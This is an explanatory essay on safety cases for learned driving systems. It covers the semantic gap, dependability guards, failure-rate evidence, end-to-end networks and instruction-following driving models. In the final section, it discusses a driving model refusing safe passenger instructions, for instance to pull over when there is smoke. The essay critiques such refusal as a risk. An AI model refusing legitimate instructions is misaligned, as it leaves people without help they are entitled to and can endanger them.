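### What the network was supposed to do

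A test can show only that a network's outputs match the test labels. If nobody can fully state what the network should do, a network with a perfect score may still not do what people wanted. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) call the difference between the intended function and the specified one a "semantic gap". They give three causes: the surroundings are complex and unpredictable, so is the system itself, and machines now make decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement.

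Suppose the shuttle should give way to anyone who is about to cross. The written requirement is to report every person within 2 metres of the crossing, and the labels mark where people are standing but not whether they are about to cross. A detector could find everyone without distinguishing a woman about to step out from a man chatting to a friend. The shuttle may then wait a long time if it stops for both, or hit the woman if it drives on whenever people stand still.

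Only part of this problem comes from deep learning. Rueß and Burton separate the difficulties of the task from those of the technique. Defining "about to cross" is a difficulty of the task, because a hand-written program would need a definition too. But a programmer would have to write the definition down, where a reviewer could dispute it, whereas a network learns one from examples, in a form nobody can read. Another weakness of the technique is that small changes to an image can alter the network's answer.

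To address the difficulties of the task, they call for risk criteria that society and the law accept, and for designs that tolerate unforeseen conditions. To address those of the technique, they say engineers should set limits on the network's uncertainty that suit the rest of the system. For example, an emergency braking system might attach a confidence level to each object's existence and position.

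Rueß and Burton also propose proving some properties of the vehicle's behaviour. They define a safety envelope S, a set of known states of the car and its surroundings, and require of the braking function EB that:

EB(S) ⊆ S

If the car starts braking inside the envelope, it stays inside. Engineers can check this with the physics of braking, but they still have to choose the right envelope, and the car has to detect correctly whether it is inside. Rueß and Burton describe their proposals as sketchy and speculative in places.

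Measuring outcomes partly avoids the gap, because an evaluator can count the pedestrians a shuttle hits without defining what a pedestrian looks like. Waymo's injury record is persuasive because it compares what happened to people, not how well a model matched its labels. But such evidence comes mostly after deployment, and it covers only the harms that somebody counts. For example, a shuttle could have an excellent collision record while frightening elderly people away from the crossing.

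### Trusting the architecture instead of the network

Another response is to make safety depend on the network as little as possible. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers need an almost complete understanding of any critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend guarding the network with simpler, conventional components. Their 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, urges developers to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

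This objection applies only to learned components and other components that engineers cannot understand. The shuttle's laser scanner works well for preventing collisions with solid objects, but it cannot detect whether a traffic light is red or a police officer is waving the shuttle through.

A vehicle needs a model of its surroundings to choose a safe action, and Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that a learned perception system usually builds it. From the dependability perspective, nobody can assure that this model is accurate, and a guard that uses the same model will share its errors. Where guards need learned perception, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying on it less, for example by using diverse channels or dividing the operating domain into very small parts. Diverse channels can still fail together, so the team has to measure how often they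 do.

The designers can also change the task. A traffic light could transmit its state by radio, which conventional equipment can receive and check. If no such substitute exists, they can make the network's errors less harmful, so that the safety case needs only a modest claim about the network:

serious injuries per hour = (encounters per hour that no guard covers) × (chance that the network fails) × (chance that a failure causes a serious injury)

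Suppose the shuttle has one such encounter every ten hours, and the limit is one serious injury in a million hours. If one failure in ten causes a serious injury, the network may fail at most once in 10,000 encounters. The team would then need 30,000 encounters without a failure, by the 3/p rule, which would take ten shuttles more than eight years at ten hours a day. If a lower speed reduces the share of failures that cause a serious injury to one in 100, the team would need only 3,000 encounters, which the same fleet could complete in 300 days.

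The dependability view is therefore right about where to start, but the developer still needs evidence about the network. Guards also protect people only from dangers that somebody foresaw, and Cruise's car had none to stop it moving with a woman underneath. For a fast car on open roads, testing before launch may still be unable to show that the required failure rate has been met. If so, the developer has no sound case for driving without a human supervisor, however well the rest of the argument is written.

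### When one network does all the driving

Most of the arguments so far divide the vehicle into parts. The team sets a maximum miss rate for the detector, a reaction time for the controller and a stopping distance for the brakes. An end-to-end driving system lacks much of this structure. Wayve's AV2.0, for example, uses a single neural network, trained directly on data, for perception, planning and control, so there is no separate detector whose misses the team can limit and count.

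A team could still apply AMLAS to the whole network, but the requirements would then be those of the vehicle, such as a maximum collision rate. These take much more evidence to support. If one in 1,000 missed pedestrians leads to a collision, showing that the collision rate is low enough takes 1,000 times as many encounters as showing that the corresponding miss rate is low enough. But tests of the whole network measure the driving behaviour that matters, including the effects of faults in the links between components that component tests would miss.

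Chen and colleagues applied their Assurance 2.0 template to AV2.0. They could not divide the driving task into components, so they divided the development process into 15 stages. Applying the template's prompts to every stage would produce a full case with at least 150 parts.

Much of the evidence in the published examples documents the process. To support the claim that suitable people planned the tests, the team supplies their CVs and a report that checks their qualifications. Other claims rely on change logs and audit reports. This evidence matters because incompetent testers can produce worthless results, but all of it could be sound while the network still failed to stop the vehicle for wheelchair users. The template helps a company organise its work, but it doesn't supply the missing argument about how the vehicle perceives and reacts.

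### Passengers who give instructions

Driving models that accept instructions in ordinary language, known as vision-language-action models, add another difficulty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about generative AI, but one of its points applies here: developers discover what such systems can do after training, rather than specifying it beforehand. So nobody can list every instruction that a driving model might follow or misunderstand.

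Yu and colleagues address this problem with their patterns for rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones. Using the driving model SimLingo as an example, they list nine situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing, and analyse what could happen in each if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction. Each pattern divides its claim by situation into smaller claims, until evidence can support them.

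This is a useful start, but the treatment of safe instructions is weaker. Yu and colleagues say the car should accept safe instructions partly to avoid penalty points in the simulator, and they do not rate the risk of refusing one. Refusal can be dangerous, for instance if a passenger sees smoke and tells the car to pull over.

The patterns also depend on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly, which the argument does not establish. The car can recognize "reverse" as a dangerous instruction only if it detects the child behind it. The SimLingo case includes a goal that the system processes camera information properly, but the paper does not develop that goal. The case also applies only to the CARLA driving simulator, so it does not support claims about real roads.

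Their procedure for building a case could also encourage confirmation bias. It includes a step to search the system's documents for evidence supporting each claim at the bottom of the argument, but no matching step to search for defeaters. Yu and colleagues plan to add patterns for ambiguous or hostile instructions and for conflicts between a model's visual and text inputs, which would fill some of these gaps.

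Some dangerous instructions are simpler to guard against. A conventional sensor on the rear bumper could block reverse gear whenever something is close behind, however the network interpreted the instruction, and the team could make a separate argument for that sensor. No comparable device can determine whether it is safe to obey "overtake that van", so the developer should allow such an instruction only with strong evidence from tests of the whole vehicle.
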